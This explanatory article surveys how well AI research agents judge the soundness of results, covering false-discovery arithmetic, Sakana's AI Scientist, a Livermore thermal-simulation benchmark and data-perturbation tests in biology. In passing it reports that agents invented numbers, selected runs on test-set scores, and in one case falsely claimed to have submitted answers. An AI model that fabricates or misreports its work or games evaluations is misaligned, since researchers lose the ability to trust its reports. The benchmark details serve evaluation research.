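# Can AI models tell robust scientific results from noise? Judging AI-generated research

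## What is a robust result, and what is research taste?

Scientists have to decide how far to trust a result and what it shows. AI agents, which are language models that act over many steps with tools such as code and web search, can now run experiments, analyse the data and write a paper on the results with little human help. Whether they can also judge their results is a separate question, and most experiments on it date from 2025 and 2026.

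An AI agent can write a paper whose methods section, figures and statistical test all look in order but whose central finding is noise, and reading the paper may not reveal this. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research from idea to manuscript. They looked for four faults: picking favorable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and reporting only the runs that came out well. They then tested how well a language model could detect these faults. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, about the same as chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code.

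### Reproduction, robustness and replication

Researchers use terms such as "reproduction" and "replication" loosely. In *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025), the Center for Open Science acknowledges that some of its own "reproducibility projects" collected new data, which most people would call replication. It now distinguishes three kinds of check. A reproduction repeats the same analysis on the same data. A robustness check applies other defensible analyses to the same data. A replication tests the same question with independent data.

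Suppose a study claims that a tutoring programme raises exam marks. A reproduction means running the study's code on its original data. If that fails, there is probably a mistake in the code or the records. A robustness test means changing the analysis, for example by adjusting for family income or leaving out pupils who missed half the sessions. If the effect vanishes, it depended on a choice the analysts made. A replication means tutoring a new set of pupils. If that fails, the first result may have been luck, or something about the new schools may have been different.

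Passing one check is weak evidence that a result will pass the others. The Center for Open Science found only modest correlations among the three checks in SCORE, a large programme on the social and behavioural sciences that reported in 2026. About half of the claims that SCORE tested on new data replicated.

A robust result, in the broad sense, is a finding that survives new data, reasonable changes of analysis and checks for error. The Center uses "robustness" more narrowly, to cover only changes of analysis. A spurious result comes from chance, a flaw in the method or selective analysis. "Robust" and "spurious" don't quite mean "true" and "false". The Center calls a finding "credible" only if its methods and evidence make it worth taking seriously, and a credible finding can still turn out wrong.

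### How chance produces findings

Most empirical papers rely on a significance test. The test yields a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is at or below 0.05. A significant result where no effect exists is a false positive. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real effect. An experiment is underpowered if it is too small to have much chance of detecting the effect being studied.

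*An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) shows that far more than one in twenty significant findings can be false when the significance threshold is 5%. If researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, tests with 80% power will detect 80 of the true ones. They will also give significant results for 5% of the 900 false ones, which is 45. So 45 of the 125 significant findings, or 36%, are false. At 20% power, the tests will detect only 20 true hypotheses but still produce 45 false positives, so 45 of 65 significant findings, or 69%, are false.

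In general, if a share π of the tested hypotheses is true, the threshold is α and the power is w, the false share of the positive findings is

α(1 − π) / [α(1 − π) + wπ].

The false-positive rate, the share of bad items that get through, is 5% in both versions of the example, but the share of bad items among those that got through differs. The same applies to any person or machine sorting sound papers from unsound ones. Even if a judge rarely passes a bad paper, many of the papers it passes will be bad if nearly everything submitted is bad.

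Low power also inflates effect sizes. In Colquhoun's simulations, significant results at a power of about 0.2 showed effects almost twice their true size, because only experiments that overestimated the effect by chance reached significance. An agent that stops at the first significant result from a small experiment will therefore tend to overstate the effect even when it is real.

The share of positive findings that are false in practice depends on π, which nobody knows. If half of all tested hypotheses are true and power is 80%, only 6% of positive findings are false. Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015), in *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’*, call Colquhoun's figure of one in ten "wholly unrealistic" for experimental science. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, had argued that most findings are false, adding bias and flexible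 analysis to the causes. Attempts to measure the false share have not settled the question. *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals* describes an earlier attempt by Jager and Leek, who took 5,322 p-values from the abstracts of medical journals and put the false share at 14%, though critics found several limitations in their method. The 36% figure only illustrates the mechanism. But the mechanism matters for automated research because π depends, as Colquhoun notes, on how good people are at guessing which experiments to do. An agent that tests many weak ideas lowers π, which makes each positive result less likely to be true.

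All this assumes one test per hypothesis, honestly reported. If an analyst runs 20 independent tests where no effect exists, each has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36%. The other 64% of the time, the analyst finds at least one "significant" result. Readers can allow for this if they see all 20 tests. The crudest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, here from 0.05 to 0.0025, but it also misses more real effects. Readers can't make such a correction if the analyst reports only the significant result, because they don't know how many tests were run.

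Luo and colleagues found a version of this selection built into both systems they examined. In machine learning, researchers hold back a test set, which they are supposed to use only once, to score the finished method. The two systems produce several candidate studies and use an internal scoring step to choose which to report. Luo and colleagues assembled five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores, then reversed only the test scores. The scoring step favoured candidates with strong test scores even when their training or validation results were weak. This happened without any instruction to cheat, because the systems' designers had given the scoring step access to test results, and it picked the run that looked best.

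A judge of results also has to know how confident to be. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the claims are right. About 80% of the claims that a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance turn out to be true. For numerical estimates, the corresponding measure is coverage, the share of stated ranges that contain the true value. An agent is overconfident if only half of its 90% ranges contain the true value. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites earlier work that found overconfidence in agents judging their own success on coding tasks, where success is much easier to define than in science.

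### What research taste consists of

Researchers use the word "taste" for decisions that no procedure settles, but they differ on which decisions it covers. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) use it for choosing what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, uses it for deciding at the outset which question to study, according to a *Nature* news story that Huxiu republished in Chinese as *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026). The broadest definition is skill in choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting their results, which is close to the one Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) adopt in *TasteVal*. Only this definition includes judging how far to trust a finding and what it shows.

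The broad definition bundles together at least five judgements, which people make at different moments and with different things in front of them.

| Judgement | What the judge has to go on | What would show the judge right |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | The state of a field | What the answer proves to be worth, often years later |
| Judging a plan | A proposal, before any data exist | Whether the study, once run, could answer its question |
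| Choosing an experiment | A fixed problem and the results so far | The outcome, in machine learning often within hours |
| Reading a result | Data, code and a record of how they came about | New data, or an answer already known |
| Judging a finished paper | Mainly what its authors chose to write | A replication, or the discovery of an error |

Skill at one of these can help with another. Somebody who predicts outcomes well, for example, will waste fewer experiments. But the feedback for each is so different that there is little reason to expect the skills to develop together. An agent working on a problem with a numerical score can get a long way by trying many changes and keeping whatever raises the score, without ever checking whether a small gain would appear again on a second run. Someone judging a plan has no score to work from, and has to see in advance that a missing control group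 will make the result uninterpretable, whichever way it comes out.

The evidence so far suggests that models are better at doing research than at judging it. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best model they tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, chose experiments more efficiently than their human experts did. Yet in the transcripts they read, models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were at the frontier on general tests of agents. The benchmark has only 92 pairs, too few to rank models reliably, but it still shows a clear gap between doing and judging. Kanke had agents propose five experiments each and rank them. The agents proposed many worthwhile experiments,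 but there was no evidence that the one they ranked first was better than the one they had written down first.

Measuring any of this requires a ground truth, the correct answer against which to score a judgement. There is usually none for the choice of questions, so evaluators use a proxy label, an imperfect stand-in such as a reviewer's score or a citation count. TastyBench, an early attempt to measure taste in models from late 2025, used citations. It started with 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models and kept the 38 that proposed algorithmic improvements for mathematics, coding and reasoning. It ranked these by citation velocity, the rate at which each paper gathered citations over its first 15 months. A model then compared the papers' core ideas two at a time, and TastyBench converted the model's choices into a second ranking. The model's score for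 taste was the correlation between the two rankings.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did about equally badly on the test. This result is hard to interpret because citations reflect fashion and fame as well as merit, a one-line idea leaves out technical detail that may determine success, and no human researchers took the test for comparison. The test's creators concluded only that the models were not superhuman, and declined to call them worse than people. Even a perfect score would have shown only that a model can predict which research will get attention, and spurious findings get attention too.

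### Systems that write whole papers

Judging research became a more pressing problem when AI systems began to produce complete papers. In 2024, Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo, released a system called the AI Scientist. *The AI Scientist* (2024) presented it as a step towards fully automated discovery and described how it proposed ideas in machine learning, wrote and ran code, plotted the results, drafted a manuscript and reviewed it. The system worked from a code template that a person had to supply.

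Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, independently tested the system by having it research energy-saving recommendation algorithms, with GPT-4o as the underlying model. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. One that ran was supposed to save energy but used more computing power, while the system reported better accuracy. Several manuscripts contained invented numbers. Each paper cost between $6 and $15. Despite these faults, Beel and colleagues thought that many reviewers who only skimmed the papers might struggle to tell them from human work.

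The second version, described in *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), needed no template. It explored many variants of an experiment in parallel, in a branching search, and carried the most promising forward. Its developers submitted three papers it had written to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in March 2026, describes the whole project.

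Sakana AI likened the submission to a Turing test for science. It was a fair success as a test of whether the paper could pass for a human one, but a much weaker test of the science. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team itself judged that none of its three papers would have met the main conference's standard.

The accepted paper also had problems that the reviewers' main criticisms did not cover. It tested whether a certain penalty during training helps a neural network handle new combinations of familiar parts, and reported that it does not. The reviewers wanted a clearer rationale, other network designs and more varied tasks. When Yamada and colleagues went through the code, they found an overlap of about 57% between the training and test sets. If a method helps with unseen expressions, a test full of expressions from the training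 set will show little of that benefit, so the negative result may be due more to the test than to the method. One caption also described a loss curve incorrectly, and another figure contradicted a claim in the text.

People had also supplied some of the judgement. The team picked three ideas from about forty, ran each several times and submitted the best manuscript from each set. Lu and colleagues say they selected partly on whether the code correctly implemented the idea and ran without errors. They point out that without this filtering the system would have written the same papers, but among many others and at greater total cost. That is a good answer to the charge that humans did the research, but it leaves open whether the system could have told which of its papers deserved submission.

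Lu and colleagues also report that the AI Scientist's papers improve steadily when it runs on newer models. An automated reviewer scored the papers, and the team checked that reviewer against the acceptance decisions of past conferences. Acceptance is again a proxy label, and any machine that learns to predict it will share its weaknesses as a measure of soundness.

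## Do models notice when a good fit gives a wrong answer?

Evaluators don't need a proxy label when they know the exact answer. Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026), in *SciResearch-Eval*, built such a test at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research centre. It uses the routine laboratory job of measuring a material's thermal properties by heating a sample and fitting a simulator to the temperature readings. The sample is virtual, and the simulator the agent receives may be faulty. For each property, the agent reports a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value.

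### How a wrong model can fit well

To fit a simulator, an analyst adjusts its unknown quantities, called parameters, until its output matches the measurements as closely as possible. If the simulator leaves something out, the fit can make up for it by moving the parameters away from their true values. *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) gives the example of a machine that turns effort x into work y. The simulator is y = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency, and the true efficiency is 0.65. The simulator leaves out friction, which takes a growing share of the work as effort rises, so the machine produces 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x). With 11 measurements at efforts between 2 and 6, the fit gives an efficiency of 0.533, give or take 0.023. With 91 measurements it gives 0.528, give or take 0.007, so the extra data make the analyst more certain of a wrong answer.

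Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, argue that getting a wrong answer from a good fit is typical of mechanistic models. Adding an unknown error term to the model gave correct predictions within the range of the data, but it recovered the true parameter only when they also made realistic assumptions about the error.

An experimenter who can choose what to measure can also reduce the error by taking data where the straight-line model is nearly right. Friction hardly matters at low effort, so the same straight-line fit to unlimited data between 0.1 and 2 gives 0.605, much nearer the truth than the 0.529 it gives between 2 and 6.

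### A plate with a hidden joint

In the Livermore tasks, a heater warms the front of a plate and the rear loses heat to the air. The agent must estimate the plate's conductivity (how easily heat flows through it), heat capacity (how much heat it stores) and heat-loss coefficient (how fast it loses heat to the air). It starts with the readings from one experiment and can design up to four more, choosing the heater's power, the duration and the positions of the thermometers. It can also run and fit the simulator within a computing budget. It then submits a range for each property, some written conclusions and a prediction for an experiment it cannot run, with three times the permitted power and duration.

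In one practice task, the plate contains a hidden glued joint. The glue resists the flow of heat, but the simulator treats the plate as a single piece, so the fit can account for the extra resistance only by lowering the conductivity of the whole plate. The best fit looks nearly perfect, but its conductivity is 12% too low.

If the simulator were right, the residuals, which are the differences between the measured and fitted temperatures, would scatter at random. Instead, they form a pattern and reach about 25 times the thermometer noise. That noise is at most 0.1 degrees in any task, so the residuals never exceed about 2.5 degrees, which is easy to overlook on a plot of the whole heating curve. An agent that notices the pattern can place thermometers inside the plate, find where the temperature drops abruptly, and work out the conductivity from the material on either side.

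### How the interval score works

Weston and colleagues grade each range with the interval score, which statisticians developed for judging forecasts. If the range runs from l to u and the true value is y, all on a base-10 logarithmic scale, the score is

(u − l) + 40 × max(l − y, 0) + 40 × max(y − u, 0).

The first term penalizes width, and the other two add 40 times the size of any miss, so lower scores are better. On a logarithmic scale, errors count as ratios, so an estimate of double the true value raises the score as much as an estimate of half. The paper gives four possible answers for a conductivity whose true value is 0.70.

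| Stated range | Contains 0.70? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 to 0.72 | Yes | 0.025 |
| 0.35 to 1.40 | Yes | 0.60 |
| 0.80 to 1.75 | No, misses by 14% | 2.66 |
| 1.15 to 1.25 | No, misses by 64% | 8.66 |

The second range runs from half the true value to double it, yet it scores far better than the third, which is narrower and only just misses. The third range has a width of log(1.75/0.80), or 0.34, and misses by log(0.80/0.70), or 0.058, which the formula multiplies by 40 to give 2.32. The fourth range is very narrow, so its width adds almost nothing to the penalty, but its miss adds 8.62.

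The multiplier of 40 also means that an agent expects its best score when it gives an honest 95% range. Suppose it raises the top of its range by a small amount d. The extra width always adds d to its penalty, but if the truth lies above the range, the penalty for missing falls by 40d. Raising the top therefore lowers the expected penalty if the chance that the truth lies above it is more than 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The same holds at the bottom, so the best range leaves a 2.5% chance at each end. Statisticians call a score that rewards honesty in this way proper. Coverage, the share of ranges that contain the truth, is not enough by itself, because an agent could get full coverage by stating enormous ranges.

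Before testing any model, Weston and colleagues ran simple scripts to check that the score ranked different strategies sensibly. On the basic tasks, a script given the true answer scored 0.009, one using a careful rule of thumb scored 0.018, and one that fitted the supplied simulator and accepted the result scored 1.54.

### Where the models fail

Nine models each attempted the test set's 93 tasks three times, for a total of 2,511 runs. Some tasks contain procedural traps: the readings may not contain enough information to determine all three properties, the simulator may use too coarse a grid, or the agent may have to choose among several simulators. In other tasks, the simulator leaves out some real physics: a glued joint, a conductivity that changes with temperature, heat radiating from the front, or heat escaping through the sides. About 30% of the tasks are controls with nothing wrong,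 which help identify agents that distrust every simulator.

The table gives coverage by type of task with each model at its provider's default settings. An honest agent would score about 95%.

| What is wrong | Sound response | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Lowest of the nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative data | Give wide ranges or run a better experiment | 98% | 97% | 100% | 83% |
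| Simulator too coarse | Refine it before blaming the physics | 100% | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Several simulators, one right | Pick the right one | 100% | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Missing physics | Detect it and allow for it | 98% | 84% | 58% | 3% |
| Missing physics, with a request for true material properties | Detect it and allow for it | 100% | 97% | 66% | 25% |
| Too coarse and missing physics | Refine, then allow for the physics | 100% | 99% | 72% | 32% |
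| Several simulators, none right | Recognise that none fits | 93% | 96% | 30% | 7% |
| Nothing (controls) | Trust the simulator | 100% | 99% | 100% | 88% |

The newer Claude models and Astra rarely fall for the procedural traps, but some weaker models do, especially when the simulator is too coarse. The models differ much more when the simulator is missing physics. On the 38 such tasks that offer no correct alternative, Fable's ranges contain the truth 99% of the time and Astra's 94%. The other seven models range from 62% for Opus to 20% for Muse Glimmer 30B, a small model that anyone can download. The tasks with several wrong simulators clearly show the same weakness, though there are only three of them. Opus always found the right simulator when it was offered, but usually failed to notice when all the options were wrong.

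The wrong answers would have been hard to catch with ordinary checks. On every run with missing physics, the newer Claude models and Astra predicted the unseen experiment within their stated range. A benchmark that graded only the fit, or even the prediction, would have passed most of these models.

### Diagnosing a flaw and correcting for it

An agent diagnoses a flaw when it works out what the simulator is missing. It corrects for the flaw when it reports the right property anyway, or a range wide enough to include it. Weston and colleagues measured the two separately. For diagnosis, they had Opus and Astra read the conclusions of every run without being told which model had written them. They counted a diagnosis only if both judges found one. The judges agreed 98% of the time, though nobody checked them against human readers. An earlier keyword search had put the share of runs in which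 Opus named the missing physics at 59%. The judges put it at 35%, because many of the mentions were not diagnoses.

This table covers the 38 tasks with missing physics. A gentle experiment uses at most half the heater power of the first experiment. The last column gives the typical error of the fit behind the final answer, divided by the thermometer noise, so a simulator that describes the data properly should score about 1.

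| Model | Coverage | Names the missing physics | Runs a gentle experiment | Answers from a single dataset | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 89% | 50% | 94% | 1.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 66% | 70% | 96% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 35% | 8% | 39% | 21.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 25% | 42% | 56% | 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 14% | 7% | 19% | 25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 3% | 17% | 4% | 27.6 |
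| Qwen3.8-27B | 38% | 14% | 31% | 28% | 14.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 30.1 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 20% | 0% | 28% | 1% | 21.4 |

Naming the flaw helps, but a model that names it can still give a range that misses the truth. When Opus named the missing physics, its ranges contained the truth 77% of the time, well short of 95%. Astra's ranges contained the truth every time it named the cause and 82% of the time when it didn't. The gap between naming the cause and giving a correct range was most striking for heat loss through the sides, which Astra named in only one of 33 runs even though its ranges on those tasks contained the truth 85% of the time.

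A practice task shows how this happens. The sample's conductivity rises with temperature, but the simulator treats it as constant. The goal is to find the conductivity at room temperature, which is 0.70. Opus heated the sample hard in every experiment, so each fit returned the conductivity of a hot sample, and it reported 1.2, with a range of 0.80 to 1.75. Astra added some gentle experiments, in which the sample stayed near room temperature and the simulator was almost right. It reported 0.70, with a range of 0.68 to 0.72. Opus already had enough data to do nearly as well, since a straight line through its two fits, extended back to zero heating, gives 0.71.

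Astra used the same approach on other flaws. It ran short experiments that ended before much heat could escape through the sides, and it put thermometers inside the plate to locate a joint. It then based its answer only on the one dataset that the simulator could reproduce. Opus usually pooled all its data, including data that the simulator could not reproduce.

It matters both whether a model runs a gentle experiment and whether it takes its final answer from data that the simulator fits. Sonnet 5.5 ran a gentle experiment in 48 runs, but in 37 of them it took its final answer from data that the simulator did not fit. Its coverage across the 48 runs was only 49%.

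The two best models succeeded because their estimates were more accurate, and their ranges were no wider than those of the others. Astra's typical error was about 0.2%, against 17% for Opus. Fable designed its experiments much as Astra did but diagnosed the flaw more often. Most of its advantage came from side heat loss, where it reached 97%. Astra's measurements are impressive, but when it doesn't diagnose the flaw, the next person to use the simulator will run into it without warning.

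### What hints changed

The failing models might have been able to take the right steps but needed a reminder. To test this, Weston and colleagues ran Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 on the 66 harder tasks with one of three short hints added to their instructions.

One hint was to widen the ranges from a fit to allow for the simulator's error, because those ranges assume the simulator is exactly right. This made no detectable difference to any of the three models. The standard instructions already included a warning that narrow ranges that miss would be penalized heavily. The models seem to have lacked a good estimate of how wrong the simulator was, which a general warning can't supply. A second hint, a paragraph of general scientific advice, raised Opus's coverage from 62% to 67% and had no clear effect on the other two.

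The third hint explicitly described Astra's strategy, which is to find conditions in which the simulator is accurate, check that it fits, and use only data from those conditions. The models followed it. Opus and Sonnet ran gentle experiments in nearly every run, and their typical error fell by a factor of 2.5. Interval scores improved 2.5-fold for Opus, 1.6-fold for Sonnet and 1.8-fold for Haiku. But coverage rose by only 4, 0 and 7 points, respectively, because the ranges narrowed along with the errors and still often missed the correct value.

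The hint helped most when the agent could follow it by lowering one setting. With a conductivity that varied with temperature, Opus's coverage rose from 73% to 98%. With a glued joint it rose only from 77% to 80%, and with side heat loss it fell from 35% to 32%. Heating gently does little to help with a joint, which resists heat flow at any power, so the agent has to reason about where in the plate the temperature drops.

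Weston and colleagues wrote this hint after studying Astra's runs on the test tasks, so it might have suited those tasks in particular. They preregistered a repeat, generated new tasks and got much the same result. Scores improved by factors of 2.2, 1.7 and 1.7, and coverage again barely changed.

### What extra reasoning changed

Longer reasoning helped far more than hints did, and it revealed an ability that Opus's default setting had hidden. Providers let users set how much a model reasons before it acts, and a model that reasons more writes more tokens, or word fragments. Opus wrote about 3,500 tokens per run at its default setting, at a cost of $0.14, and 47,000 at its second-highest setting, at a cost of $1.54. At the higher setting, its coverage with missing physics rose from 62% to 97%, its interval score improved 28-fold, and it named the missing physics in 92% of runs.

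The other Claude 5.5 models improved too. At maximum effort, Sonnet reached 89% coverage for $1.61 a run, and Haiku reached 90% for $0.09. Astra reached 94% at its default setting, using 3,300 tokens and costing $1.04, and 100% at maximum effort for $3.10. Fable used 21,000 tokens and cost $1.56 to reach 99%. When Fable reasoned about as briefly as Astra, its coverage fell to 80%. The ranking at default settings therefore reflects both skill and how long each provider lets its model reason.

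Extra reasoning did not make Opus behave like Astra. Even at maximum effort, Opus ran a gentle experiment in only 18% of runs. It improved mainly by choosing more carefully among the data it already had and by stating its uncertainty honestly. This is good judgement about results, but it depends on having at least one trustworthy dataset.

Length alone doesn't explain success either. Qwen3.8-27B wrote about 70,000 tokens per run by default but reached only 38%. Sonnet 4.5, Gemma and Muse showed no detectable gain in interval score at their highest settings. For Sonnet 4.5 and Muse this is a weak test, because they wrote only 1.5 and 1.3 times as much as before.

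Opus also made a new kind of error at maximum effort. In 33 of 198 runs it used up its token allowance without submitting an answer, and in 16 of those it falsely reported that it had submitted one. When Weston and colleagues doubled the allowance, 22 of the 33 runs ended in a real submission, so the allowance caused most of the missing answers, though the false reports were the model's error.

### One problem studied in depth

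All of this evidence comes from a single physical problem, which Weston and colleagues deliberately chose to study in depth. A benchmark that collects hundreds of problems from many fields can seldom supply an exact answer for each. It can show that models sometimes fail, but it is poorly suited to showing why. Here the evaluators know what is wrong with each simulator and by how much, so they can trace a failure to its cause and test the effect of changing one thing, such as a hint. They can also check the simulator against exact solutions from physics. Weston and colleagues add that recognising a wrong model, and taking measurements that work around its flaws, is not a skill specific to heat conduction.

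That last claim is plausible, but a benchmark on one problem can't establish it. Frochte and Schmidt (2026) provide some support in *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*. They gave agents descriptions and measurements of five devices and asked for working physical models. One agent's model of a battery-driven motor matched all the data supplied to within 1.03 times the sensor noise and passed five further experiments that no agent had seen. Yet the modelled motor took in 31.4 kilojoules of electrical energy and delivered 59.2 kilojoules of mechanical energy. In this type of motor, a single constant links voltage to speed and current to torque, but the agent had fitted it as two separate numbers. A simple energy balance exposed the mistake, which more measurements of the same kind could not have done.

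More often, agents failed to fit the data well enough in the first place. Frochte and Schmidt counted 58 failed runs on the simulated devices by models that could match the data down to the noise on at least one task. In 39 of these, the agent submitted a fit that missed the acceptance threshold on the data it had been fitting. In a follow-up, stating the threshold in the task led agents to compare their fits with it, and more of them passed. The threshold may have helped because it gave agents a definite check to make, unlike the general call for wider ranges at Livermore, which did not help. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, however, solved all four simulated systems in every attempt.

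The ranking of models may not carry over to other fields. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested agents on 20 real decisions about what to do next in drug discovery and genomics. Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Opus 40.5%, although the two models were far apart at Livermore. The tasks differ in scoring as well as subject, since LabBench scores a choice against what the laboratory decided.

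Simulated samples are also tidier than real ones. The hidden flaws are classic pitfalls of thermal measurement, but a real plate might have several at once, along with a badly attached thermometer or an undocumented fault. Models could well do worse on unfamiliar flaws. For the planted flaw in which conductivity changes with temperature, the benchmark counts the room-temperature value as correct, although an average over the experiment would be defensible. This ambiguity can't explain the main result, because Opus did worst on side heat loss, where it doesn't arise.

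The largest gap is the lack of a human baseline. Weston and colleagues released an interface that would let people try the tasks, but collected no human results. A fair comparison would need care, because people would see plots where agents see summaries of the data. The 95% standard comes from what the agents were asked to state, and working scientists often miss it too. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) compared 41,000 published measurements of 3,200 quantities. If the stated uncertainties were right and followed a bell curve, two measurements of the same quantity would differ by more than twice their combined uncertainty about 5% of the time. The actual rate was 16% in nuclear and particle physics, 18% in medicine and 35% when several laboratories measured the same thing without knowing the expected answer. According to *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, Henrion and Fischhoff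 had found that the error bars on physical constants were also too small, with one exception.

These figures can't be converted into a coverage score, because they compare measurements with one another, and laboratories that use the same method can make the same errors. They do make it likely that human experts would also fall short of 95% on some of the Livermore tasks. It is unknown whether experts would do better or worse than Opus at its default setting.

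## Do agents' conclusions follow from their data?

The Livermore agents could get the right answer only from their measurements, because the samples were virtual and their properties had never been published. Most tests of data analysis use published studies, so an agent may already know what the data are supposed to show. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) checked for this by changing the data and seeing whether agents changed their answers. Claude agents answered 95% of the original questions correctly, but they also responded to the changes as the data warranted in only 41% of cases.

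### Changing the evidence

Zhang and Li used 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark built on published studies of gene activity in single cells. They picked questions that one simple statistic could settle, and made three altered copies of the data for each question. For the null copy, they shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the samples without changing the right answer. For the withdrawal copy, they removed the evidence for the right answer. For the flip copy, they made the data support a different option. They recomputed the statistic on every copy to confirm the edit had worked. They also had to erase traces of the editing, because one agent had discovered a swap from an old file name inside a compressed file.

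Evidence-grounded accuracy is the share of cases in which an agent meets three conditions:

- on the original data, it gives the correct answer;
- on the withdrawal copy, it changes its answer or states that the data cannot settle the question;
- on the flip copy, it chooses the option that the data now support.

One question is which of four genes (PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 or PAX7) identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells, and PECAM1 scores highest. Zhang and Li withdrew the evidence by deleting PECAM1 from the data. To flip it, they instead swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell.

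All 16 runs chose PECAM1 from the original data, so accuracy on this question is 16 out of 16. All 16 also chose it after that gene was deleted from the data, though the three Claude Haiku 4.5 runs stated that the data were insufficient to choose. Claude Opus 5.5 noted that the gene was missing and picked it anyway as "the only option left". After the swap, the data supported PAX7, but only five runs chose it: the three by Haiku and two by GPT-5.6 Terra. Only Haiku's three runs therefore count as evidence-grounded. The benchmark still scores PECAM1 as correct after the swap, so it gives full marks to the 11 runs that ignored the change and none to the five whose answers matched the data.

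The table gives the results for all 18 questions. Zhang and Li ran Biomni, a scaffold for biology, once per question and the other agents three times.

| Agent | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Follows flipped evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
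| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni with Sonnet 5 | 100% | not tested | 67% | 39% |

The newer Claude models did no better than the older one. Haiku 4.5 had the lowest accuracy but the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, partly because it often changed its answer after a withdrawal without mentioning that anything was missing. Under a stricter definition that requires the agent to mention the missing data, every agent scored between 17% and 28%. Six agents are too few to show that knowing more makes a model attend less to data, but the table shows no sign that the problem is going away.

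There are two good reasons to think the 41% figure is too harsh. First, an agent that has to choose one of four options does nothing wrong by ruling out three. When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, the credit Claude agents earned on withdrawn evidence fell by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on intact data. Second, a biologist who saw PAX7 behaving like PECAM1 might suspect a labelling error and keep the textbook answer. However, in most runs where agents kept the original answer after a flip, they never mentioned a conflict, although they seldom claimed that the data fully supported the answer. When a flip looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, agents followed it only slightly more often, at 67%.

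### Why prior knowledge can pass for inference

The Claude agents got 83% of the questions right without any data. An agent that already knows the answer can still load the data, run a sensible analysis and report the result, and its transcript will look like that of an agent that worked the answer out. Zhang and Li prove that reading the transcript cannot distinguish the two. If two agents write the same code, see the same output and give the same answer, anyone who sees only that run has to give them the same mark, even if only one of them would have answered differently given different data.

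To test whether prior knowledge was interfering, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten questions with meaningless codes. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, about what guessing would give, while accuracy with data hardly changed, so the agents could do the analysis. With the codes, they also followed flipped evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, and evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%. The codes may also have removed other useful cues, but the agents most likely improved because prior knowledge no longer competed with the data.

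Prior knowledge is usually useful in science, and the measure doesn't penalize an agent for having it. But an agent that relies on the expected answer will report it regardless of the data. This is most dangerous when a study contradicts what the field expects, because reviewers who share the expectation will find nothing odd.

### From bad data to a false lead

Agents can also take data too much at face value. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this could mislead a laboratory. Measurements of RNA in single cells can pick up stray RNA from elsewhere in the sample. In the example, an agent misses this contamination, sees more RNA from some gene in one group of cells, and accepts the gene as a marker of that group. It then proposes that the gene drives the group's behaviour, and the laboratory tests the wrong gene in its next experiments.

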